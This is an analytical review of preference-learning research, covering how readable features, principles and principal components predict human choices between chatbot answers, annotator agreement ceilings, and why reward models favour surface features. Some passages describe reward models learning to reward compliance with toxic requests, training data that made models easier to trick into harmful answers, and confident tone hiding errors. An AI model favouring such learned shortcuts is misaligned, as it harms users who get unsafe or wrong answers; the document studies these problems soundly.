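The 67% figure is an average of five very different numbers. A handful of readable features captures almost all of the predictive signal that a trained network does on LMArena, but less than a third on Anthropic-HH. Choosing the longer answer also works poorly on Anthropic-HH, where it is right only 52% of the time.

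Most of the shortfall arises before the autoencoder is applied. The features achieve 84% of the full embeddings' gain, again as an average of ratios, and on Anthropic-HH, using the full embeddings instead of the features still leaves about 70% of the gap to the reward model. Those embeddings don't include the prompt. In a separate test on Anthropic-HH, adding terms for how the answer relates to the prompt raised the AUC slightly, from 0.647 to 0.674.

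An AUC can make a predictor sound more accurate than it is. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.672 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 62%, and an AUC of 0.766 to about 70%.

Thirty-two is just a convenient number of features. Movva and colleagues tried between 16 and 128, and the larger sets predicted choices no better. But they found 72 distinct readable features in Community Alignment when they allowed 128, compared with 24 when they allowed 32, so the smaller set left many differences undescribed. Measuring how many dimensions the signal has would need other methods. In an earlier workshop version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings can predict.

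Counting the features that significantly predict the choice does not settle the question either, because smaller effects become detectable with more data. Seven features were significant on LMArena and 29 on Community Alignment, the largest of the datasets.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found that more readable features predicted AI judges' choices less accurately. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 pairs of responses from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. The same kind of autoencoder predicted their verdicts with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, and 18 of its 32 features had a faithful description. Using 32 features from a network trained to predict the verdicts raised the AUC to between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of those features could be put into words. The readable features therefore achieved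 only 35% to 47% of the trained network's gain over chance, and their descriptions missed most of what drove the verdicts.

### Do the features match people's own reasons?

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose an answer. Movva and colleagues had an AI judge compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features active for the same pair of answers. The judge found that 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. For example, one annotator wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and the feature for lists was active. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 of the most predictive features and found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful.

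However, people's stated reasons can be a poor guide to why they chose as they did. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an NVIDIA dataset, only 5.9% of the written justifications mention style, such as politeness or persuasiveness. The instructions told annotators to concentrate on substance, and they may well have done so. But people can also be influenced by a feature without noticing it, or not mention it because they know it isn't supposed to count.

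### What the answers differ in

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, but the two datasets measure different preferences. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values. These are similar in style but differ in content, for instance in whether they recommend luxury or a small budget. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, explains that the values were varied because answers sampled in the ordinary way are so alike that training on them can miss common preferences.

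A list of features can predict people's choices fairly well while describing only a small part of how the options differ. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model propose reasons for choosing one option over another and condensed them into a few named dimensions. For films, wines and moral dilemmas, 10 or 15 dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options. For language models' answers, 15 dimensions captured 6%. They compared answers from across the whole collection, so much of the remaining variation is probably due to subject matter.

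### What people chose

The table shows some of the features that Movva and colleagues found. For each feature, it gives the change in win rate at equal length, in percentage points, and the share of pairs in which the feature was active.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
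| PRISM | Gives several informative sentences | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Gives direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of a list | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Anthropic-HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
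| Anthropic-HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

In almost every dataset, people favour answers that address the question directly and answers with visible structure rather than plain paragraphs. The preference for structure has exceptions even within a dataset. LMArena also has a feature for answers without lists or multiple options, with an effect of +6.

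Most of the other features predict choices in only one dataset, and some have opposite effects in different datasets. Movva and colleagues had an AI judge mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on Anthropic-HH. An informal tone helps on LMArena, but in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of all the features compared. Reddit users like critical answers that stress what could go wrong, but Community Alignment annotators don't.

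The prompts differ as much as the voters do, so these results don't show that the groups simply have opposite tastes. A joke in reply to a casual Reddit post is different from a joke in reply to someone asking for help. Whether the disagreement comes from the voters or the prompts may not matter much to anyone who trains on a mixture of datasets, because the labels conflict either way unless the reward model can tell the contexts apart.

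Sustainability is the clearest example of a misleading feature. Its 34-point penalty in Community Alignment probably reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant advice rather than hostility to environmental concerns, since three quarters of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. When one person asked for ideas for a stylish outfit for a formal event, for example, the rejected answer opened by saying that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise any mention of the environment, including in answers to people who asked about it.

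### Changing a thousand labels

In the LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature is strongest, one answer correctly declines a toxic request, the other often complies, and voters overwhelmingly choose the answer that complies. A second feature, for answers that avoid sexual content, has an effect of −14, and this effect persists after controlling for refusals.

Movva and colleagues took data from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons and swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. They then trained a reward model on the relabeled data and tested it on RewardBench 2. Swapping the labels raised accuracy on safety from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) and hardly changed accuracy on the other subjects.

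This is the strongest evidence in the study that the features affect what a reward model learns, because it comes from changing the data and measuring the effect. It doesn't show that voters' dislike of refusals caused all of the original failure. Swapping a label removes a bad example and adds a good one, so some of the improvement may come from the added examples. The 46% score is also still far below the 97% that the best Skywork model scores on the same test.

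The same swap changed LMArena's rankings. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on its rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues used this kind of analysis to audit data before training. They look for features that separate preferred from rejected answers, and a developer can then remove the unwanted ones from the training signal. Their audit of Dolci, a widely used open dataset, suggested that training on it would weaken a model's safeguards, and models trained on it did become easier to trick into harmful answers.

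Two limits apply to all of Movva and colleagues' results. First, they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because correctness could dominate those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their figures therefore don't cover the subjects in which learned reward models are furthest ahead of simple rewards. Second, the effects are correlations. People who prefer answers with headings may be responding to something else that such answers tend to have. However, Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal.

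### Principles in place of features

An older method asks a language model for the reasons directly, without using embeddings. Constitutional AI trains a model on judgements that an AI makes from a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works in reverse, starting with the judgements and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

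A language model reads each labeled pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to the data, and the program ranks the principles by correct verdicts minus wrong ones. The top-ranked principles, five by default, form the constitution. The test is to have a language model judge new pairs with the constitution in its prompt.

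This test is almost uninformative on ordinary human preferences, because a model such as GPT-4o already agrees with people without a list of principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels. Using principles that the method found from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of new reversed labels, compared with 27% when it chose the better answer without them. With 324 pairs, the figures were 61% and 34%. So a few sentences can contain a lot of information about a dataset, even when they contradict what the model would otherwise choose. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles.

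Individual principles predict very little. On the Chatbot Arena data, "prefer the overly lengthy answer" applied to 97% of pairs and was right on 57% of those. The principle favouring numbered lists was right on 62% of the pairs it applied to, but it applied to fewer than half of all pairs, so someone who followed it and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time.

Findeis and colleagues caution that several different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that none of them shows what the annotators were thinking.

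Movva and colleagues compared their method with the older Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each method on each dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed that LMArena users voted against refusals. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to produce broad principles, such as answering with specifics. Some of these still helped predict the labels when both sets of features were in the same regression, so each method finds things that the other doesn't.

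### Is preference "multi-dimensional"?

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict the choices in Anthropic-HH, first from the text alone and then with four extra numbers: the answer's length, a flag for refusals, a toxicity score and the similarity between prompt and answer. The best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84 and its pairwise accuracy from 72% to 83%. They conclude that human preference signals are inherently multi-dimensional, which seems to conflict with the idea that a short list of features can predict people's choices.

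The conclusion is probably true, but this experiment tests it only weakly. A program computed all four numbers from text the model could already read, so the gain shows that the model had failed to extract something useful from that text. Movva and colleagues' reward model reached 0.789 on a filtered version of the same dataset from text alone, which suggests that the 0.74 baseline was weak. Oprea and Bâra did not train a model on the four numbers without the text, so we don't know how well those numbers predict choices by themselves.

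They also stress that the features work in combination, since each one has nearly the same distribution among preferred and rejected answers. The refusal flag, for instance, is on for 72% to 73% of both, which suggests that it responds to a lot besides refusals. But those distributions pool all the prompts, and toxicity may vary so much between prompts that pooling hides a consistent difference within pairs. Their own results for single features point more towards overlap than combination. Added alone, toxicity raised the AUC by 0.06, similarity by 0.05, length by 0.03 and the refusal flag by 0.02. These gains sum to 0.16, but adding all four features together raised the AUC by only 0.10.

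In any case, the two studies don't conflict. "More than one dimension" is compatible with four features or with 32.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Because people disagree, no predictor can match every label, but the rate at which two people agree is not necessarily the limit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats it as the limit for 5,651 pairs of research reports, each labeled by three experts. The experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time and the paper's model was right 65.7% of the time, so the paper concludes that the model closed most of the gap.

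The real limit is usually higher. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two answers. Two people picked at random agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$, but a predictor that always names the popular answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time. In general, if $a$ is the average rate of agreement and there are no ties, the ceiling for predicting one person's choice lies between

$$a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

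The upper value, which gave the 84% for InstructGPT's labellers, holds when people disagree to the same extent on every pair. The lower value holds when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, because nothing can predict choices on the split pairs better than chance. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel plans, makes the first assumption with three possible verdicts and calculates a ceiling of 83.9% on accuracy from an agreement rate of 71.7%.

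Agreement varies widely with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people redo their choices three days later without seeing their earlier answers.

| Comparison | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| More persuasive argument | 56.0% | 56–67% |
| Same person, three days later | 68.0% | 68–80% |
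| Better research report | 71.4% | 71–83% |
| InstructGPT labellers | 72.6% | 73–84% |

The ranges are approximate because people could sometimes declare a tie, and the second row is based on only 75 comparisons. Even so, people agree with themselves no more often than the experts agree with one another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found similar instability in PRISM, where one annotator scored the same answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual consistency of older datasets at 60% to 75%.

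Majority votes raise the ceiling further. If all the research reports were equally contested, a perfect predictor would match 92% of the majority verdicts of three experts, and 65.7% would no longer look close to the ceiling. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five raters per pair, estimates the ceiling more cautiously. It assumes that a predictor can get every clear majority right but can only guess when the raters split three to two. That gives a ceiling of about 78%, which implies that about 44% of the pairs were split this way.

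Some published agreement figures are much higher, partly because of how the data was prepared. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first annotations reached only 0.465, and the final figure uses only the three annotators per sample who agreed most. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports 0.890 with a version of kappa that gives small disagreements less weight. Agreement also depends on whether ties are included. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between annotators were between a tie and a definite choice, and when both annotators picked a side, the average kappa was 0.68.

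The 67% is a share of what one reward model could predict, and that model was right about 70% of the time. If the ceiling for these datasets is between 71% and 83%, the readable features capture between 38% and 58% of the possible improvement over guessing. This is a rough estimate because the agreement rates come from other data. A larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, did no better on Community Alignment (68.7% against 68.6%), so either the ceiling there is low or the remaining improvement is hard to learn from the available labels.

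Predictors tend to fail on the same pairs that people disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled every item and were unanimous on about a quarter. An AI judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the human verdict 93% of the time on those items, but 76% of the time on items where only two of the five had agreed.

When annotators disagree, a predictor that doesn't know who is choosing can't match all of their choices, and much of the disagreement is a matter of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs on which annotators clearly disagreed, which made up 39% of one dataset and 24% of another. The most common cause was how much detail the answers gave, which played a part in about 40% of the sampled cases, followed by formatting and by prompts that allowed more than one reading. Errors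 in the answers played a part in 14% to 24% of cases.

Differences in taste are partly predictable. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, although the general trend strongly favors lists. When they let the weight on this one feature vary by annotator, 16 conversations from each person were enough to raise the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by about 1 point.

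## Is the signal in preference data low-dimensional?

On average, 32 readable features captured two thirds of what a reward model could predict about people's choices. Results like this suggest that the signal in preference data is low-dimensional. But researchers use that term for three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

### What counts as a dimension

One claim is that a short list of named features, such as "uses lists", predicts most of the choices in a single dataset. The 32-feature result supports this claim for some datasets.

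A language model internally represents each answer as a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Another claim is that only a few directions in that space matter for people's choices.

The remaining claim is about people. Their tastes differ, but a few types of taste, mixed in different proportions, might account for the differences.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If everyone wanted only correct answers, one named feature would explain every label and tastes wouldn't differ, but a network might need many internal directions to work out which answers were correct. If instead half of all people loved jokes and half hated them, a single difference in taste would separate people, but knowing whether a response contained a joke wouldn't help predict the pooled labels.

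A Bradley–Terry reward is a single number by construction. It can depend on one input, as a word count does, or on thousands, so we can't infer from the single output how many things people care about. The same is true of the last layer of a reward model, which usually computes the score as $r(x,y) = w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the network's list of numbers for the answer and $w$ is a list of weights. The weights define one direction in the space of $\phi$, so one direction is enough to compute the score in every such model, whatever it has learned.

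The number of inputs that works best for a single score also doesn't have to equal the number of things that matter to people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One arises when the features can't distinguish two answers that people do distinguish, and the other when pooled preferences form a cycle. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the features don't separate A from C, the model has to predict an even split between them. Richer features remove that problem but expose the cycle, which no set of scores can fit.

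In these experiments, which included ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and the best number varied between datasets. A model with enough data could ignore an unhelpful feature, so the higher loss with more dimensions probably comes partly from imperfect fitting.

### Principal components of answer differences

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for important directions inside the network. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which it varies most, and so on.

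The points here are differences between answers. For each preference pair, Luo and colleagues compute

$$z = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$$

A reward direction $w$ ranks the pair correctly when $w\cdot z$ is positive. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the differences vary in each direction, and it equals the average of $zz^\top$ when the differences average zero. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. Each is a direction $v$ for which $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the variance along $v$.

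To connect this with reward models, they start from the usual training objective with a penalty on large weights. At the best $w$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(w\cdot z))\,z\big] = 2\lambda w$$

where $\lambda > 0$ is the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ turns a score gap into a probability. For small gaps, $1-\sigma(t)$ is roughly $\tfrac12 + ct$ for some constant $c$. If the differences average zero, the $\tfrac12$ drops out, leaving

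$$\Sigma w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\,w$$

This is the equation for an eigenvector, so the learned reward direction should be a principal component. Luo and colleagues describe the link between the two methods as approximate.

They applied PCA to about 550,000 preference pairs, using features from two existing reward models. Then they used each of the top components as a reward and compared it with a reward head (a final layer) trained on the same features and pairs. The table shows pairwise accuracy for the 2-billion-parameter model. The last three rows come from RPR, a benchmark in which the better answer has more of a particular quality. Components are numbered from 0.

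| Test | Trained head | Best component | Its number |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 0 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 75.9% | 82.1% | 32 |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |

The direction of greatest variation did as well as a trained reward head. This also held for an 8-billion-parameter model, where the direction scored 86.9% and the reward head 86.2%. Humour and user-friendliness appeared in later components. These results suggest that one direction captures the general preference and a few dozen others capture more specific tastes.

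The later components have an unfair advantage, though, because Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 on the test data itself. Some RPR categories have little more than 80 pairs, and on a set of that size, the best of 100 scorers guessing at random would get about 64% right. The humour result of 96% is well above that, so it isn't just luck, but smaller gains over the trained head could be.

### Variation is not preference

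The derivation has a problem with a sign. The constant $c$ is $-\tfrac14$, so the last equation gives a variance of $-8\lambda$ along $w$. A variance can't be negative, so the only remaining solution is $w = 0$, a reward that scores every answer the same.

This happens because the derivation assumes that the differences average zero. The average difference between preferred and rejected answers is exactly what a reward model needs to learn. If we keep it and call it $m$, the same approximation gives

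$$w = 2\,(\Sigma + 8\lambda I)^{-1} m$$

where $\Sigma$ is again the average of $zz^\top$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The reward direction now starts from the average difference, and the inverse reduces the weight on directions in which answers vary a lot. PCA favours those directions.

In an invented example, four pairs of answers differ in accuracy and length. The preferred answer is always 1 point more accurate, but it is 3 points longer in two pairs and 3 points shorter in the other two. Accuracy predicts all four choices and length predicts only two, but PCA on these differences ranks length first because it varies more. The accuracy difference is the same in every pair, so subtracting the average reduces it to zero.

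Labels affect PCA only through the average that it subtracts, because swapping the preferred and rejected answers turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, so a "humour" direction might give jokes higher or lower scores. Luo and colleagues therefore include every component together with its negative, and choosing between the two requires labeled examples.

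The most likely reason the first component worked so well is that its features came from networks already trained as reward models. That training pushes preferred and rejected answers apart along the reward direction, so the largest differences between answers should lie roughly along it. PCA may just have recovered the direction that the earlier training produced.

Luo and colleagues also tried features from Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model. A weighted mixture of principal components scored 83.0% on RewardBench, compared with 75.9% for a trained head and 77.0% for a mixture of random directions. This suggests that PCA finds something useful without a reward model's features. But the researchers chose the weights using 15 labeled examples per category, and the result doesn't show that the first component would work alone.

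Much of the gain in the main experiment also came from having many directions to choose from, even random ones. With five labeled examples per quality to set the weights, the 2-billion-parameter model's average on RPR rose from 71.4% for the trained head to 84.8% with random directions and 90.0% with principal components, so random directions gave about 70% of the full improvement.

### Counting directions in a network

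*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies more on the labels to choose directions from a sparse autoencoder. It takes 128 directions that were active more often in good answers than in bad ones, and 128 with the opposite pattern, then feeds an answer's position along these 256 directions into a small network. Trained on 1,000 labeled samples, the network matched or beat most fine-tuned reward models on tests of truthfulness, safety and resistance to adversarial prompts. But 256 isn't a very small number of directions, each test was narrow, and 1,000 samples is little data for fine-tuning a large model.

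Named dimensions can also miss part of a reward model's behaviour. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measured how close a reward model's internal representations of answers were to the typical representation for each of several named preferences. Some answers were far from all the typical representations, so it is unclear what the model based those answers' scores on.

A more basic difficulty with counting directions is that very different directions can produce nearly the same reward. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a shared reward direction to each, using features from a Skywork reward model. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, where 1 would mean identical. Yet the scores they produced had a correlation of 0.92, and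 the two directions predicted choices about equally well.

This is possible because answers hardly vary along many of the 4,096 dimensions. Two reward directions can differ a great deal along those dimensions without changing any ranking. So the "direction of human preference" in a network is much less definite than the scores it produces, and a count of directions depends heavily on how the network arranges its features.

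### Do people differ in only a few ways?

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report that 21 categories capture over 89% of preference variation between individuals. They call these categories a canonical basis, a standard set from which we could build any person's preferences. They compare the categories to the few traits that personality researchers use to describe people.

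Vodrahalli and colleagues started with 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For each one, they gave GPT-4o both answers and the user's choice, and it listed the most likely stylistic reasons for that choice. This produced 4,469 distinct phrases, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. These covered over 89% of the phrases.

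The 89% is therefore a share of GPT-4o's phrases. The method never compares one person's choices with another's, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the variation between people the categories explain. The most common categories are clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%), which nearly everyone wants. They are also broad. "Clarity" alone contains 474 phrases, including "situational awareness".

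As a check, 50 people said why they thought someone else had preferred one answer to another. The reasons they could choose from included the one GPT-4o had written for that pair of answers. They chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time, which Vodrahalli and colleagues take as evidence that the categories cover over 90% of real preferences. The low figure shows that GPT-4o's explanations are plausible, but it doesn't show that 21 category names could replace them.

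Some of the categories correspond to differences that a model can learn. Training on only the pairs labeled "concise" cut the length of a model's answers by 60%, and training on a single category produced a clear improvement for nearly 40% of the categories.

Low-rank reward models address differences between people directly. In *LoRe* (2025), Bose, Xiong and colleagues give person $i$ the reward

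$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y)$$

Everyone shares the $B$ basis rewards $R_b$, and people differ only in their weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1. If one basis reward favoured detail and another favoured brevity, someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would mostly want detail. Only $B$ weights have to be learned for a new user, so a few of that user's choices might be enough.

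Bose and colleagues tried values of $B$ between 2 and 50 and kept whichever worked best on validation data. They don't report the values chosen or how much of the variation between people the basis explains. Their evidence is predictive accuracy. On PRISM, personal weights predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for one reward shared by everyone. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%. The highest accuracies, 94% to 96%, came from simulated users whose preferences were constructed as weighted mixtures of ten reward models and so had at most ten dimensions.

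The PRISM result has not held up. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected one as a list. The rejected answers therefore reached the network with brackets and quotation marks around them, and a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. In their runs, correcting the format cut accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Correspondence with the LoRe team indicated that the bug had affected the published figures. Meanwhile, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on LoRe and cites it for the observation that a low-dimensional space can capture the diversity of people's preferences.

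### Looking for personal taste

Eldagla and colleagues then built a version that splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Removing the personal part shows how much accuracy depends on it. They tested this version on 200 Community Alignment annotators, half of whom had made at least 225 choices.

The shared part predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model. The personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. It didn't help even for the people with the most data, and learning personal weights for new users never worked better than giving them the shared weights. The personal part didn't reliably help on PRISM either.

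A null result like this could mean that the method can't detect personal taste, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on artificial differences in taste. They simulated 60 people who disagreed sharply, and personal weights predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. They also added two artificial groups with opposing tastes to the real PRISM features, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences in taste.

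The method could still miss weaker differences between people. It assigned about half of the simulated people to someone else's direction, even though their tastes were strong by design. Its features also came from a reward model trained to give every user the same score, which may have discarded information about tastes that vary. Letting one named feature, the preference for lists, vary by annotator did bring a small gain on Community Alignment. So the experiment found no reliable personal dimensions in the features it used, but this doesn't show that people's tastes have few dimensions.

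The evidence that a few dimensions help is better outside chatbot answers. In preregistered experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, about 450 people made choices about moral dilemmas and about 450 others chose films. Restricting each person's model to ten named dimensions improved predictions of that person's other choices, and worked better than restricting it to random directions. When there are only a few choices per person, a short list of sensible dimensions limits the accidental patterns a model can learn.

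Some disagreement isn't a difference in taste in the first place. Suppose 60% of labels favour answer A. Perhaps 60% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or perhaps everyone is undecided and picks A 60% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that single anonymous labels can't distinguish these cases, but repeated labels from the same people can. If $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$ are one person's two labels for the same pair, with 1 for A and 0 for B, the lasting part of the disagreement is

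$$\text{Cov}(Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)}) = \mathbb{E}[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}] - \mathbb{E}[Y]^2$$

This is $0.6 - 0.36 = 0.24$ when tastes are fixed and $0.36 - 0.36 = 0$ when everyone is undecided. Counting types of taste before separating out the noise could give a number that is too high or too low.

### Differences that the answers never showed

The main objection to all these estimates is that a dataset can reveal preferences only about the ways its paired answers differ. If no pair differs along a direction $v$, then $v\cdot z = 0$ for every pair, and the rewards $w$ and $w + v$ predict the same choices, however strongly people care about $v$. We can therefore recover at most as many preference dimensions as there are dimensions along which the paired answers differ. The objection applies especially to PCA, which hardly uses the labels and mostly describes the answers.

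*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives evidence that sampling hides real preferences. In its survey, 15,000 people in five countries chose among hand-picked answers to everyday prompts. Many of the answers varied along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression. People's choices spread across all four combinations. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers were secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched 41% of the people surveyed.

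Sampling several answers didn't help much. On average across the models, a set of four sampled answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one security-minded answer 30% of the time. When a prompt asked for four answers with diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Four standard training methods had limited success moving a model towards any of these values using ordinary samples, including PRISM's answers from 21 models. All four worked substantially better with the deliberately varied sets.

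The survey probably exaggerates how much individuals differ. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of them on these two dimensions. If the prompts were evenly divided, each score rests on about seven choices, and someone who picked at random would typically score 0.15 away from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. Random choice would also centre people's scores on the balanced answers, but it doesn't affect the models' scores, which lay almost entirely to one side.

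So the objection holds for ordinary preference datasets. Low dimension in such a dataset may reflect the language models that wrote the answers, and people may care about many qualities that didn't vary between the answers. But the objection doesn't explain every result. Community Alignment used deliberately varied answers, and Eldagla and colleagues still found no benefit from personal weights there. Answers also aren't alike in every respect. Among the chatbot answers that Wojtowicz and colleagues collected, even the best possible 15 directions would capture only about 40% of the variation, although much of the rest may come from differences in subject matter.

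### Short names for hard judgements

Features that can be described in a few words can still take a lot of computation to measure. Wojtowicz and colleagues described each dimension briefly, but they used a 32-billion-parameter language model to place each option on it. The relevance term in Kim and Seo's formula also depended on a trained network.

A hand-written reward can therefore replace a reward model without much computation only if its features are also easy to compute, as length and bullet points are. Correctness is a single yes-or-no feature, but a scorer must be able to check a mathematical proof to judge whether it is correct.

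## Why do reward models lean on surface features?

Reward models give a lot of weight to surface features such as length and bullet points, partly because these are easy for a network to learn. People also like some of these features, others happen to correlate with quality in the training data, and training can turn a slight tendency into a strong one. The cause matters when deciding whether to correct the model. If people want lists, a reward model that favours lists has learned a real human preference, and removing that preference would be a mistake.

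### What people like and what they miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, while a separate group marked specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, looked for factual errors in the answers. The researchers then checked about 60 answers of each kind themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

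| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

About 60 answers are too few to show that tone changed the true error rate, but the difference between 2% and 25% is too large to be chance. Some of that difference comes from the method, since a majority verdict among several crowdworkers discards an error that only one of them noticed. Majority voting alone wouldn't explain why the gap was widest for the authoritative answers.

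How assertive an answer sounded also correlated with its overall rating, at 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that people reward confidence for its own sake. Either way, a reward model trained on such ratings can learn to score a confident tone highly, even when it hides a mistake.

More recent studies also find that presentation affects people's preferences. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants considered AI and human annotators equally accurate but preferred the AI overall, citing its consistency, clarity and accessible formatting. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific passages that a language model had polished, mostly because they found them clearer and more exciting. These preferences may be reasonable, since a clear explanation is better than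 an obscure one with the same content. Preferring better presentation does harm only when the better-presented answer has worse content.

### Features that the data ties to quality

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took 200 answers for each of several formats and removed only that format to isolate its effect. This left two versions of each answer with the same content. The table shows how often a judge or reward model preferred the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

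| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias reward model | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |

A figure far below 50% also indicates a bias, such as FsfairX's bias against emojis. OffsetBias fine-tuned FsfairX on data meant to remove several other biases, which accidentally raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

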